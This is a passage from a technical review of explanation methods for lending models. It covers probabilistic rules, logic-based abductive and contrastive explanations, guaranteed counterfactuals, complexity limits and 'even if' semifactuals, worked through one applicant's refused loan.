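Only the exact rule is both perfectly sufficient and perfectly necessary. The rule with $50,000 is perfectly sufficient, but it would lead Mr Jones to think he needs $15,000 more than he does. The rule without a debt limit is perfectly necessary, but a few people who satisfy it would still be refused.

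A rule can have a high value and still omit a small exception. Suppose that, under Model C, ten of the 565 people who earn less than $35,000 have an MBA and earn at least $34,000. The rule "income of at least $35,000" then has a value of 0.98, although it leaves out the MBA.

SNRE, the method built on this measure, bounds its region with a curved surface instead of a box. The surface is given by an equation with squares and products of the features. The program gradually moves the surface in whatever direction increases the product, while learning which features the region can ignore. To test the region, it fills in the ignored features with values from other people and averages the results.

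Chen and colleagues tested SNRE on neural networks that recognise poisonous mushrooms, detect fraudulent websites, and predict credit risk in two datasets. They compared it with 17 other methods on data withheld from all the methods.

| Data | SNRE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| Late payments | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Fraudulent websites | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| German credit | 0.750 | 0.720 |

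SNRE has an advantage here because, unlike most of the other methods, it directly maximises the measure used in the test. Six of the others don't produce regions, so the researchers built boxes from the features those methods selected. A plain decision tree scored only 0.29 on the mushrooms, although trees classify this dataset very well. The way the test fills in features may have put the tree's rules at a disadvantage. The lower figure for German credit shows that no method found a region there that was close to both necessary and sufficient.

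The estimate is unreliable when the sample is small. In a simulation with one draw from inside the region and one from outside, wrong regions sometimes got high values by chance. With more draws, the correct region clearly had the highest value.

### Slanted boundaries

Boxes are easy to read because each feature has its own range, but for the same reason they can't express a trade-off between features. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least $27,000. Mr Jones owes $8,000, so a raise to $35,000 would get him the loan. The largest box with its corner at that point is an income of at least $35,000 and a debt of at most $8,000. But every $1,000 he repays lowers the income he needs by $1,000, so if he repaid $2,000, an income of $33,000 would be enough. The box excludes that combination, and a set of boxes can only approximate the trade-off in steps.

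Chen and colleagues compared different shapes of region on two datasets, and curved surfaces did best or nearly best on both. In a two-dimensional example where the true region was a tilted ellipse, a box couldn't match the tilt.

A curved region is harder to read, because describing one over five features takes 21 numbers, none of which is a limit that an applicant can look up. For the bank in this example, a short equation is clearly better than either a curved region or a set of ranges, which supports White and d'Avila Garcez. For Models C and D, two or three ranges are clearer than any equation.

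### Exceptions near the edge

All of the methods above estimate their rules from samples, and most tolerate some exceptions. People who follow a rule are especially likely to be among these exceptions, because they usually do no more than the rule requires and so end up at the edge of its range.

Suppose that under Model C, 30 of the 1,000 applicants earn between $34,000 and $35,000, 435 earn more, and only ten of the 30 have an MBA. The bank approves 445 of the 465 people who earn at least $34,000, or 96%. With τ at 0.9, T-CREx could therefore return "income of at least $34,000" as a valid rule. If Mr Jones gets a raise to exactly $34,000, the bank refuses him, as it refuses everyone in that range without an MBA. The 96% is correct for the people who already meet the rule, but most of them earn far more than $34,000.

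Bewley and colleagues measured how far each person was from the nearest point that satisfied the rule, but did not check whether the model gave the desired decision at that point. Guidotti and colleagues did test this for LORE. A bank can easily run such a test by entering the applicant's data into the model with the smallest change that satisfies the rule. If the model still rejects the application, the bank can move the rule's limit until the model approves it.

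Two rules that allow exceptions can contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues note that one anchor may predict approval and another refusal for the same person. They consider this unlikely and suggest raising the required precision if it happens.

### Surrogates and data

Except for Anchors and SNRE, which query the model directly, these methods read their rules from a surrogate, a tree or forest that imitates the model. A rule can then be true of the surrogate and false of the model. If the model is itself a tree ensemble, the bank can avoid this. As *Counterfactual Maps* explains, an existing technique can rewrite any such ensemble as a single set of labelled boxes that gives exactly the same decisions. In the worst case, though, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble, and the bank would still have to combine them into rules that someone could read. (Ruling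 out exceptions for other kinds of model requires a proof, which is the subject of the next section.)

Even with a perfect surrogate, rules that rely on probabilities change with the data. If next year's 1,000 applicants include 100 people who earn at least $35,000 but owe more than $10,000 and, as before, 400 who meet both conditions, the accuracy of "income of at least $35,000" under Model D falls from 92% to 80%. T-CREx would then add the debt limit, although the model hasn't changed. If the data contain nobody who earns at least $35,000 but owes more than $10,000, the rule without the debt limit is 100% accurate, and T-CREx won't add the limit even at the strictest τ.

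## Explanations with logical guarantees

A proof can rule out the exceptions that probabilistic rules allow, because it covers every input the model could receive, including applicants unlike any in the data. To get a proof, the bank writes its model as a set of logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that meet all the conditions and can prove that none exist. The bank might ask the solver to find an applicant who earns $32,000 and gets the loan. If the solver proves that no such applicant is possible, an income of $32,000 guarantees a refusal. This approach requires access to the whole model, so an outsider who can only enter inputs and see scores can't use it.

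### Why this decision, and why not another

An *abductive explanation* answers the question "why?". It is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the present decision, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why not?". It is a minimal set of features that can change the decision when all the others stay fixed. Write *v* for the input and κ for the model's decision. Before we require minimality, the condition for a set *X* to be abductive is

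$$\text{for every } x:\ \text{if } x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in X,\ \text{then } \kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

and the condition for a set *Y* to be contrastive is

$$\text{for some } x:\ x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\notin Y,\ \text{and } \kappa(x)\neq\kappa(v)$$

A set is minimal if removing any feature makes it stop meeting its condition. Another set that meets the condition may have fewer features.

The model with three yes-or-no features outputs "yes" when (*x*₁ and *x*₂) or *x*₃ holds. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs "no".

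| | *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 0 | *x*₂ = 1, *x*₃ = 0 | *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 1 | *x*₂ = 1, *x*₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *x*₁ = 1 | No (the input) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Holding *x*₂ and *x*₃ at 0 leaves only the two inputs in the first column, and both get "no". If *x*₂ is free, the input can become (1, 1, 0), and if *x*₃ is free, it can become (1, 0, 1). Both of these get "yes", so {*x*₂, *x*₃} is the only abductive explanation. These two "yes" inputs also show that {*x*₂} and {*x*₃} are contrastive explanations. There are no others, because changing *x*₁ alone doesn't change the decision and every larger set contains *x*₂ or *x*₃.

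The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one feature from each set in a collection. The proof builds on Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. If an abductive explanation shared no feature with some contrastive one, we could change the decision without changing any of the values that are supposed to guarantee it. Conversely, if a set of features doesn't guarantee the decision, changing some features outside the set reverses it, and those features include a contrastive explanation that shares none with the set.

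For the three simple lending rules from the discussion of combinations, the explanations of Mr Jones's refusal are as follows.

| Whom the bank approves | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People who earn at least $34,000 and owe at most $6,000 | {income}, {debt} | {income, debt} |
| People who earn at least $35,000 or owe at most $4,000 | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
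| People whose address and phone number are from the same region | {address, phone} | {address}, {phone} |

In the top row, the abductive explanations show that his income alone is enough to get him refused, and so is his debt. Neither a list of abductive explanations nor a list of minimal counterfactuals distinguishes the other two rules from each other.

The duality also helps catch mistakes. In an example from the 2020 paper, a decision tree predicts whether someone will read a text. The person skips long texts, reads short ones in a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation. But the contrastive explanations are {length} and {author, thread}, which have a second minimal hitting set, {length, author}. This is also an abductive explanation, because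 the person reads short texts by known authors in either kind of thread. So for a short follow-up by a known author, the tree checks three features although two would guarantee the result. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses this kind of redundancy to argue that even decision trees, usually considered easy to interpret, need explaining.

None of this helps Mr Jones much yet. Under Models A, B, C and D, his only abductive explanation is {income}, and so is his only contrastive one. Neither includes an amount, whereas the original letter mentioned $35,000. Amgoud and Cooper object that contrastive explanations in general guarantee only that some change would work, without specifying which, and so are of no use to a person.

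### Widening a value to a range

Mr Jones's abductive explanation guarantees a refusal at exactly $32,000, although $31,000 would obviously have got him refused too. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, widen each value in an abductive explanation to the largest set of values that still guarantees the decision. They call the result an inflated explanation. Their program works like this:

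1. It finds an abductive explanation. A standard way is to hold every feature at its present value and then free them one at a time, holding a feature again if the solver finds an input that gets another decision.
2. It chooses an order for the features that are still held.
3. If the next feature is a category, it tries adding each of the other categories and keeps those that cause no exception.
4. If the next feature is a number, it asks whether the feature can go all the way to the top of its scale. If not, it raises the upper limit in small steps until the solver finds an exception, then goes back one step. It lowers the lower limit in the same way.
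5. It keeps the widened range in place while it works on the next feature.

In their main example, a student's final mark is the higher of two numbers: the mark for a research project, and a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). All marks run from 0 to 10. A final mark of at least 7 earns a B, and at least 9 earns an A. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. The quiz and project marks alone guarantee the B, because the project keeps the final mark at 8 or more, and with a 5 in the quiz the average can't exceed 8.5, which is too low for an A.

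With steps of 0.2, the project mark widens to the range from 7 to 8.8, and the quiz mark to the range from 0 to 6.6. The ends of the project range show the cutoffs for a B and an A, although the cutoff for an A is actually 9 and the range stops at 8.8 because of the step size. The quiz range ends at 6.6 because 6.8 is the first mark tested at which someone with a perfect exam and perfect homework would get an A, even though this student's own grade doesn't change there.

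A tree ensemble's score can change only at a split value, so the program gets exact limits by testing the intervals between split values instead of taking small steps.

Every income below $35,000 guarantees a refusal under Model B, but only incomes below $34,000 do under Model C, because an applicant with an MBA who earns $34,000 gets the loan. If the bank tells Mr Jones both that $35,000 would have been enough and that a refusal is certain only below $34,000, he can infer that another feature matters between those two incomes. To identify that feature, the bank can use the solver to find an approved applicant who earns $34,500, and that applicant will have an MBA.

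### Why the order matters

When one feature can compensate for another, the order the program chooses affects the ranges. For example, the bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least $27,000. Mr Jones earns $32,000 and owes $8,000, and only the two values together guarantee his refusal.

- If the program widens income first, the range is every income below $35,000. His debt can then go up but not down, so the explanation is "income below $35,000 and debt of at least $8,000".
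- If it widens debt first, the range is every debt above $5,000. His income can then go down but not up, so the explanation is "income of at most $32,000 and debt above $5,000".

Both guarantees are correct, and neither range can grow while the other stays the same. But someone who reads the second explanation may think the model has a threshold at $32,000, which is only his own income. An end of a range marks a feature threshold only if it does not move when the other ranges change.

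Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) respond in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* by looking for the explanation that applies most broadly. They argue that people usually want only one explanation, and that the broadest is the most likely to seem sensible. For Mr Jones, this criterion only narrowly favours one explanation over the other. Of all combinations of income up to $100,000 and debt up to $50,000, the explanation that widens income first covers 29.4% and the other covers 28.8%.

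In tests on 38 datasets, Izza and colleagues could widen values on all but three. The models were random forests of 100 trees, and finding and widening an explanation took seconds for most datasets. On the slowest dataset, each explanation took more than two minutes. Widening doesn't reduce the number of features in an explanation, however. The average explanation involved about two of nine features on one set of loan data, but 12 of 21 on German credit data.

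### Guarantees about the score

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), a paper on explaining a model's confidence, points out that the usual guarantee covers only the predicted class. That guarantee therefore can't distinguish Model A from Model B. The bank could instead ask which incomes guarantee that Mr Jones's score stays at 0.40. Under Model A, the only such income is $32,000. Under Model B, every income below $35,000 qualifies, which proves that the score is flat up to the threshold.

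A plot of 301 scores would also show him this and is easier to make. Unlike the plot, the proof rules out a narrow step between the plotted points and shows that his debt and education make no difference to the flat region.

### Listing every nearest counterexample

In their 2026 work on formal counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues return to the philosophical idea behind the "closest possible world". According to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if *A* were true, *B* would be true" holds when *B* is true in all the closest worlds where *A* is true. Counterfactual explanations usually describe only one of these worlds.

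Their *closest-world explanation* lists them all. It measures distance by the number of features changed and joins with "or" all the closest inputs that reverse the decision. Three inputs are one change away from (1, 0, 0), and two of them, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), get the answer "yes". The explanation is therefore that the answer would have been "yes" if *x*₂ or *x*₃ had been 1.

With numerical features, the list can be very long. Changing only Mr Jones's income to any amount from $35,000 up gives a separate entry, so there are 65,001 entries for whole-dollar incomes up to $100,000. If the model treats income as continuous, the list is infinite. All these entries leave his debt and education unchanged, so a reader can't learn from them about the MBA in Model C or the debt limit in Model D.

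### What has to change and what has to stay

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a shorter explanation with a stronger guarantee, which they call a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*. It has three parts. The *changed features* are a minimal set that can reverse the decision. The *witness* is an input that gets the other decision and differs from the original only in those features. The *support* is a set of features that have to keep their original values. The explanation guarantees that

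$$\text{if } x_i=y_i \text{ for all } i\in\gamma \ \text{ and }\ x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in\delta,\ \text{ then } \kappa(x)\neq\kappa(v)$$

where γ is the set of changed features, *y* is the witness and δ is the support. Features in neither set can take any value.

A program can build one in two steps. It first finds a contrastive explanation and a witness for it. It then finds an abductive explanation, containing all the changed features, for the model's decision on the *witness*. The other features in that explanation are the support.

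Such an abductive explanation always exists because the set of changed features is minimal. Suppose that some set of the witness's values guaranteed the new decision without including one of the changed features. We could then set that feature back to its original value and keep the new decision. This would reverse the original decision with fewer changes, which contradicts minimality. The program therefore only has to test whether it can free the unchanged features.

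For the input (1, 0, 0), one contrastive explanation is {*x*₂}, with (1, 1, 0) as its witness. The program first tries to free *x*₁, but (0, 1, 0) gets "no", so *x*₁ has to stay at 1. It then frees *x*₃, which can take any value because both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) get "yes". The support is therefore {*x*₁}, the enabling condition that a plain counterfactual leaves out. If the program starts from {*x*₃} instead, it can free both other features, so the support is empty.

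An example from Amgoud and Cooper shows why the support matters. A model selects an outing for a friend: the beach on hot days, the mountain on freezing days if she likes skiing or on mild days if she likes climbing, and the cinema otherwise. It is freezing and she likes reading, so the model selects the cinema. If she liked skiing instead, it would select the mountain. But on a mild day it would select the cinema for a skier too, so Amgoud and Cooper call this change only weakly valid. The change is guaranteed to work when the freezing weather is given as its support.

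Under Model D, Mr Jones's changed feature is income, the witness has an income of $35,000, and the support is {debt}. He learns from this, as he would from Beckers's account, that he should keep his debt at $8,000. The bank could then widen the witness's values into ranges, as Izza and colleagues do, and obtain the full rule that income must be at least $35,000 and debt at most $10,000.

Between them, these guarantees separate all four models.

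| Model | Incomes that guarantee a refusal | Incomes that guarantee a score of 0.40 | Support for the raise to $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below $35,000 | Exactly $32,000 | None |
| B | Below $35,000 | Below $35,000 | None |
| C | Below $34,000 | Below $34,000 | None |
| D | Below $35,000 | Below $35,000 | Debt |

No single column is enough, so the bank still has to decide what to ask. A support also depends on the order in which the program tries to free features. If either of two features could protect the new decision, the support contains only one, and the applicant doesn't hear about the other.

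### Tests on trees and small networks

Ignatiev and colleagues computed these explanations on a laptop for the 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets mentioned earlier, with a limit of five minutes each. They trained boosted trees and a small neural network on every dataset.

The closest-world lists, tried only on the trees, were often too long. In 428 cases, or 11%, the program ran out of time. The completed lists had 118 entries on average, and the longest had 17,697. Conjunctive explanations were always completed within the time limit, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks.

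The researchers compared them with three methods that return a single counterfactual instance: DiCE, Wachter and colleagues' method, and Growing Spheres, which samples random points at increasing distances from the input.

| Model | Method | Counterfactuals found (of 3,755) | Average number of features changed | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
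| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Trees | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 41.1 |
| Networks | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 |

The guarantee therefore doesn't require people to change more features. The comparison puts Wachter and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because that method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. The researchers also had it aim for a probability of 1, which requires larger changes than reaching the cutoff. DiCE, the stronger baseline, changed fewer features than the conjunctive explanation in 13% of cases for the trees and 20% for the networks. This can happen because a minimal set of features isn't necessarily the smallest one.

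The guarantee's value depends on how many features outside the support are free to vary. The support averaged about eight features for the trees and 21 for the networks. For the trees, 58% of all features could take any value. This figure slightly overstates the method's benefit, because some trees ignore many features anyway. Among the features that the trees used, 49% were free.

For the networks, only 17% of features were free. In 22% of explanations, the support contained every unchanged feature, so the guarantee covered only the witness, as with an ordinary counterfactual. One reason is that the solver often returned a witness at the decision boundary, where a tiny change in another feature can reverse the decision. When the researchers moved the witness away from the boundary without changing more features, the share of free features rose to 22%, and the share of explanations that covered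 only the witness fell to 12%.

### Adding a guarantee to an existing counterfactual

A bank that already uses DiCE can keep it and compute an abductive explanation for the counterfactual instance that DiCE returns. Ignatiev and colleagues also tested this approach. For the trees, it left 57% of features free and took 1.8 seconds on average, about as good as the conjunctive explanation on both measures. For the networks, the two approaches also left almost the same share of features free.

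They see it as a drawback that the abductive explanation may not include all the features changed in DiCE's counterfactual. It left out at least one of these features in 23% of cases for the trees and 9% for the networks. With counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method, the figures were 99% and 83%.

But these omissions seem useful. Suppose Model B makes the decision, and DiCE's counterfactual for Mr Jones is to earn $36,000 and repay $2,000. The abductive explanation for the resulting profile is {income}, which means that the higher income guarantees approval whatever he owes. The repayment is therefore unnecessary, and the bank can remove it from its advice. By the same reasoning, at least 23% of DiCE's counterfactuals for the trees included an unnecessary change.

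### Why exact answers can be expensive

All these procedures call the solver a modest number of times, but a single call can take a long time. Amgoud and Cooper show that when the features are yes-or-no and the model is a logical formula, one call per feature is enough to find most of the kinds of counterfactual they define. The exceptions are counterfactuals that must be the nearest or change the fewest features.

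*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what is known about how hard these explanations are to compute. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Efficient algorithms can find the nearest counterfactual for a single decision tree or a single linear classifier. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large class of other problems. This would prove that P = NP, which most experts believe to be false.

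Semifactuals, or "even if" explanations, are no easier to compute. Under one definition, a semifactual is the smallest set of features that guarantees the present decision, which is the smallest abductive explanation. For neural networks, finding this set belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still. Under another definition, a semifactual is the largest change that leaves the decision the same, and finding it for a neural network is about as hard as finding the nearest counterfactual.

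Artelt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best answer is hard in general. They consider the total that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which combines the miss in the score with the distance. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2<sup>*p*(*n*)</sup> of the lowest possible, where *n* is the size of the model and *p* is any polynomial. If *p*(*n*) = *n* and the model has 100 units, the factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, as well as for tree ensembles and models that copy the decisions of the most similar past cases.

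That number is so large because the lowest total can be very close to zero, and then any miss in the score is a huge multiple of it. It doesn't mean that counterfactuals will be 10<sup>30</sup> times too far away, which is impossible with the yes-or-no features that the theorems assume.

The results are also about the worst case. The general problem is NP-hard, but exact searches on forests of 100 trees took seconds in experiments by Parmentier and Vidal and by Khouna and colleagues. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics often produce useful explanations, and suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. They think some types of model may be unsuitable where the law or the stakes require an exact answer.

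Model size remains a practical limit. The trees in the experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues had at most four levels, with 50 trees for each possible decision. The networks had between 273 and 1,121 learned numbers, about as many as the law school network of Wachter and colleagues. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, report that these methods often scale poorly as the number and depth of the trees grow. They study ensembles of rules instead, which have a simpler structure. A bank might therefore explain a modest credit model in this way, but these experiments don't suggest that it could explain a language model.

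### Applicants who could not exist

The guarantee also covers inputs that describe no real person, so a support can contain unnecessary conditions. Suppose Model B had a branch that refuses 20-year-olds who have worked for 15 years. No such person exists, but the solver checks that combination too. To guarantee Mr Jones's approval at $35,000, the support has to include his age or his years of employment, so he gets a warning he doesn't need.

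This is the opposite of the problem with rules learned from samples, which can omit a real debt limit because few people in the data exceed it. A bank can reduce the problem by adding constraints to the solver that rule out impossible combinations. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. It defines new types of abductive explanation that respect the constraints, which a program can generate from all possible inputs or from a dataset. A program that uses only a dataset, though, can again miss a condition that matters to someone unlike the people in the data.

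A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. CRIL, a French research laboratory, has published test files for a 2025 paper that reported bugs in PyXAI, a program for computing formal explanations. One of the bugs concerned the rule for breaking ties. This could matter to Mr Jones because his score at $35,000 is exactly at the cutoff under all four models. If the solver counts 0.50 as a refusal and the bank's system counts it as an approval, the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one the bank uses. The bank can check the witness by entering it into the real system. It can't fully check a guarantee about every input this way, but it can test a few thousand random inputs that meet the conditions, and a single refusal would show that the guarantee is wrong.

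## "Even if" explanations

A semifactual is a changed input that receives the same decision as the original. People usually state it with "even if", as in "Even if you had earned $34,900, we would have refused you." *Even If Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), a survey of the subject, gives the example of a trainee doctor who learns that a tumour half the size would still have needed surgery. The survey counts semifactuals as a special kind of counterfactual, since both describe something that didn't happen. But a semifactual search looks for a large change that leaves the decision the same, whereas a counterfactual search looks for a small change that alters it.

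Mr Jones knew from the letter that an income of $35,000 would have been enough. But unless the bank also guaranteed that its search had found the lowest sufficient income, $33,000 might have been enough too. If a higher income never counts against an applicant, the sentence about $34,900 rules this out, and he now knows that the minimum income he needs is between $34,900 and $35,000.

Under Model D, Mr Jones can learn from a semifactual, but not from any minimal counterfactual, that the raise works only while his debt stays under some limit. An example is "With a debt of $12,000, we would refuse you even at $35,000". From this he learns that the limit lies somewhere from $8,000 up to $12,000, but not that it is $10,000.

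The score can change without changing the decision, so the sentence about $34,900 can't distinguish Model A from Model B. The bank would have to add the score: "Even at $34,900, you would still have scored 0.40."

*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) defines an alterfactual as the largest change to an input that keeps both the decision and the distance from the decision boundary the same. It is meant to show which features are irrelevant. Alterfactuals can't distinguish Models A and B either, because the two models have the same boundary. Under Model D, they also fail to pick out irrelevant features. If the maximum income is $100,000, the alterfactual for Mr Jones is a man who earns $100,000, has an MBA and owes $13,000. The bank refuses him too, and he is also at distance 3 from approval, even though income and debt both matter.

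### Looking for a large change

There is no agreed formal definition of a good semifactual. As Artelt and colleagues note, the change should be as large as possible but involve as few features as possible, and these aims conflict. Most methods settle for a large change to a single feature. (Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Even-if Explanations*, find that linear and tree-based models are easier to explain this way than neural networks.)

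The size of a change alone is a poor guide to whether an "even if" explanation is useful. The largest change to Mr Jones's income that keeps him refused is a fall to zero, but it doesn't help him to hear "even if you had earned nothing, we would have refused you". Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, instead maximise "gain", which is positive if the person would welcome the change and negative if not. Someone has to define gain by hand for each person. They also think semifactuals suit approvals better than refusals. A refused applicant who hears only what wouldn't have helped may feel helpless, while an approved one can use knowing that half the down payment would have been enough.

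This suggests a simple way to find Model D's debt limit. The bank starts from the counterfactual in which Mr Jones earns $35,000 and gets his loan, and asks how far his debt could rise without changing that decision. The answer is, "Even if your debt rose to $10,000, you would still get the loan." This explanation changes one feature and states the enabling condition exactly. A one-feature search from his actual application can't find the limit, because at an income of $32,000 the bank refuses him whatever he owes.

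Some methods choose a real person from the data instead of inventing an input. Aryal and Keane's survey introduces one called Most Distant Neighbor. To find a semifactual about income, it considers the refused applicants who earn more than Mr Jones (and, separately, those who earn less) and gives each one the total

$$\frac{\text{features that match}}{\text{all features}}+\frac{\text{income gap}}{\text{largest income gap}}$$

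Suppose Model D has refused two other people without MBAs. One earns $34,500 and owes $8,000, and the other earns $90,000 and owes $15,000. The first scores 0.67 + 0.04 = 0.71 and the second scores 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, so the method picks the high earner. If the bank then tells Mr Jones that it would refuse him even if he earned $90,000, that is false, because it would approve him at that income with his own debt.

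In the survey's tests, the method often picked people who differed in several features. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, therefore divide the total by the number of features that differ. The two applicants now get 0.71 and 0.67, and the method picks the one on $34,500. Aryal and Keane compared this version with seven other methods on seven datasets. Four of the eight methods use a counterfactual to guide the search, but this made no consistent difference. No method did best on most measures.

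A bank that has already plotted Mr Jones's score against his income can read the semifactual from the curve without any of these methods. It is the last refused income before $35,000.

### What readers conclude

Semifactuals tend to make people think a feature mattered less. McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, asked 367 students to imagine being an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle. The runner chooses the better known of two painkillers, feels sick from it, and misses a medal by a tenth of a second. The students rated how far the choice of drug had caused the loss, from 1 to 9. Those who had first completed a sentence beginning "even if" averaged 4.82, compared with 5.67 for those who hadn't completed a sentence. Completing an "if only" sentence made no reliable difference. In a separate comparison, students who read that the other drug had the same side effects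 averaged 4.26, and students who read nothing about its effects averaged 5.25.

The lower rating is reasonable if both drugs would have made the runner sick. A lower rating would be a mistake for Mr Jones under Model B, where only income matters. He could be told truthfully that another $2,900 wouldn't have helped, and conclude that his income wasn't the problem. The preference for large changes makes this worse, since the "best" semifactual is an income of $34,999, one dollar short of approval. Giving him the counterfactual as well would largely prevent the misunderstanding.

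The risk is greater with enabling conditions. Under Model D, "even if you had owed nothing, we would have refused you" is true, but Mr Jones could easily take it to mean that the bank doesn't care about debt. If he then gets his raise and borrows another $4,000, the bank will refuse him again. In their survey, Aryal and Keane warn that semifactuals can discourage people from questioning a decision and could be misused to do so. They ask for verification that the unchanged decision doesn't depend on subtle interactions with other features.

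### Adding a reason to the "even if"

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, take a different approach to those other features and try to name one of them. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and an approved loan of $20,000. He could have borrowed $65,000, though not $70,000, and the explanation should add that his fair credit score makes this possible. Their idea is that as the loan grows, its size counts less and less in favour of approval, while his credit score counts for more, even though the credit score itself stays the same. They call this a seesaw. The method works as follows:

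1. It takes one feature as the key feature and searches for plausible inputs that change it as much as possible, change the others as little as possible, and get the same decision.
2. For each candidate, it creates ten inputs along a straight line between the original and the candidate.
3. It computes every feature's contribution to the decision at each of these points.
4. It measures each contribution's trend with Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of points, subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises, and divides by the number of pairs, so the result runs from −1 to 1.
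5. It keeps the candidate in which the key feature's contribution falls most consistently, with a tau below −0.3. The other feature whose contribution rises most consistently becomes the reason.
6. It repeats this with each feature as the key feature and reports the explanation with the strongest fall.

Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large it is. On ten points, a contribution that rises by 0.001 at every step has a tau of 1, while one that jumps by 0.3 halfway along and is otherwise flat has a tau of only 0.56. In a model with thresholds, the method could therefore rank a feature that hardly matters above one that matters a lot. The paper's formal definition uses the total change, which would reverse the ranking in this example.

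A more serious problem with step 3 is that its contributions are "main effects", which *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) defines as a feature's SHAP value minus its share of the interactions with other features. Aryal and Keane chose main effects to see how each feature's influence changes independently. But if a credit score starts to count for more because the loan has grown, that change is an interaction, so the subtraction removes it.

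Mr Jones's neighbour earns $32,000 and owes $12,000. Under Model D, the bank would refuse her even if she earned $90,000, because of her debt. Suppose half of all applicants earn at least $35,000, half owe at most $10,000, and income and debt are unrelated. The table gives the contributions towards her refusal, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0.

| Her income | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt | Main effect of income | Main effect of debt |
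|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $90,000 | −0.125 | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The SHAP values show the seesaw clearly. The main effect of her debt doesn't move, so the method has no grounds for naming it.

The same thing happens whenever features interact only in pairs, because the subtraction removes exactly the half of each interaction that SHAP had added. This leaves the feature's own effect, which depends only on its own value. With three-way interactions, SHAP assigns each feature a third of the interaction but the subtraction still removes half, so the main effect can change, but in the opposite direction to the interaction. The main effect can also change if the candidate slightly changes the other feature's value. Any rising main effects must come from one of these two sources, and neither is the mechanism in the story about Mark.

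### How often the pattern appears

Aryal and Keane first looked for the seesaw in a sample of 10,300 of the best semifactuals from the eight older methods, across seven datasets. They found it in 9,175 (89%), and the share was similar in every dataset, from 86% to 92%. These figures are hard to interpret because the pattern requires only that some other feature's contribution rises, which could often happen by chance in datasets with 5 to 23 features. We would need to know how often the pattern appears after arbitrary changes that keep the decision.

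They then ran the new method on about 38,000 cases from five datasets. On four of the five, nearly all of its semifactuals showed the seesaw, and on every dataset more of them did than with the older methods. This is expected because the method selects for the pattern, so its good results on the usual measures count more in its favour. On all five datasets, its semifactuals changed fewer features than the best of the older methods' semifactuals and lay more clearly on the original side of the decision. On most datasets, they also made larger changes and were more plausible as inputs. Aryal and Keane acknowledge that the method is slow when there are many features.

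### Which explanation people preferred

Two user studies adapted the design of an earlier study by Kenny and Huang, in which people rated semifactuals as more useful than counterfactuals for approvals but less useful for refusals. In 2024, Aryal and Keane had listed that earlier study among those with design flaws. Each new study had 15 participants, who read 32 descriptions of loan applicants, half approved and half refused. For each applicant, they chose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful.

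In one study, participants chose between a plain semifactual and the same sentence with a reason added. They chose the version with the reason 69% of the time for approvals and 80% for refusals. In the other study, they chose between a semifactual that the method rated as good and one that it rated as bad, neither of which gave a reason. They chose the one rated as good 69% of the time for approvals and 81% for refusals.

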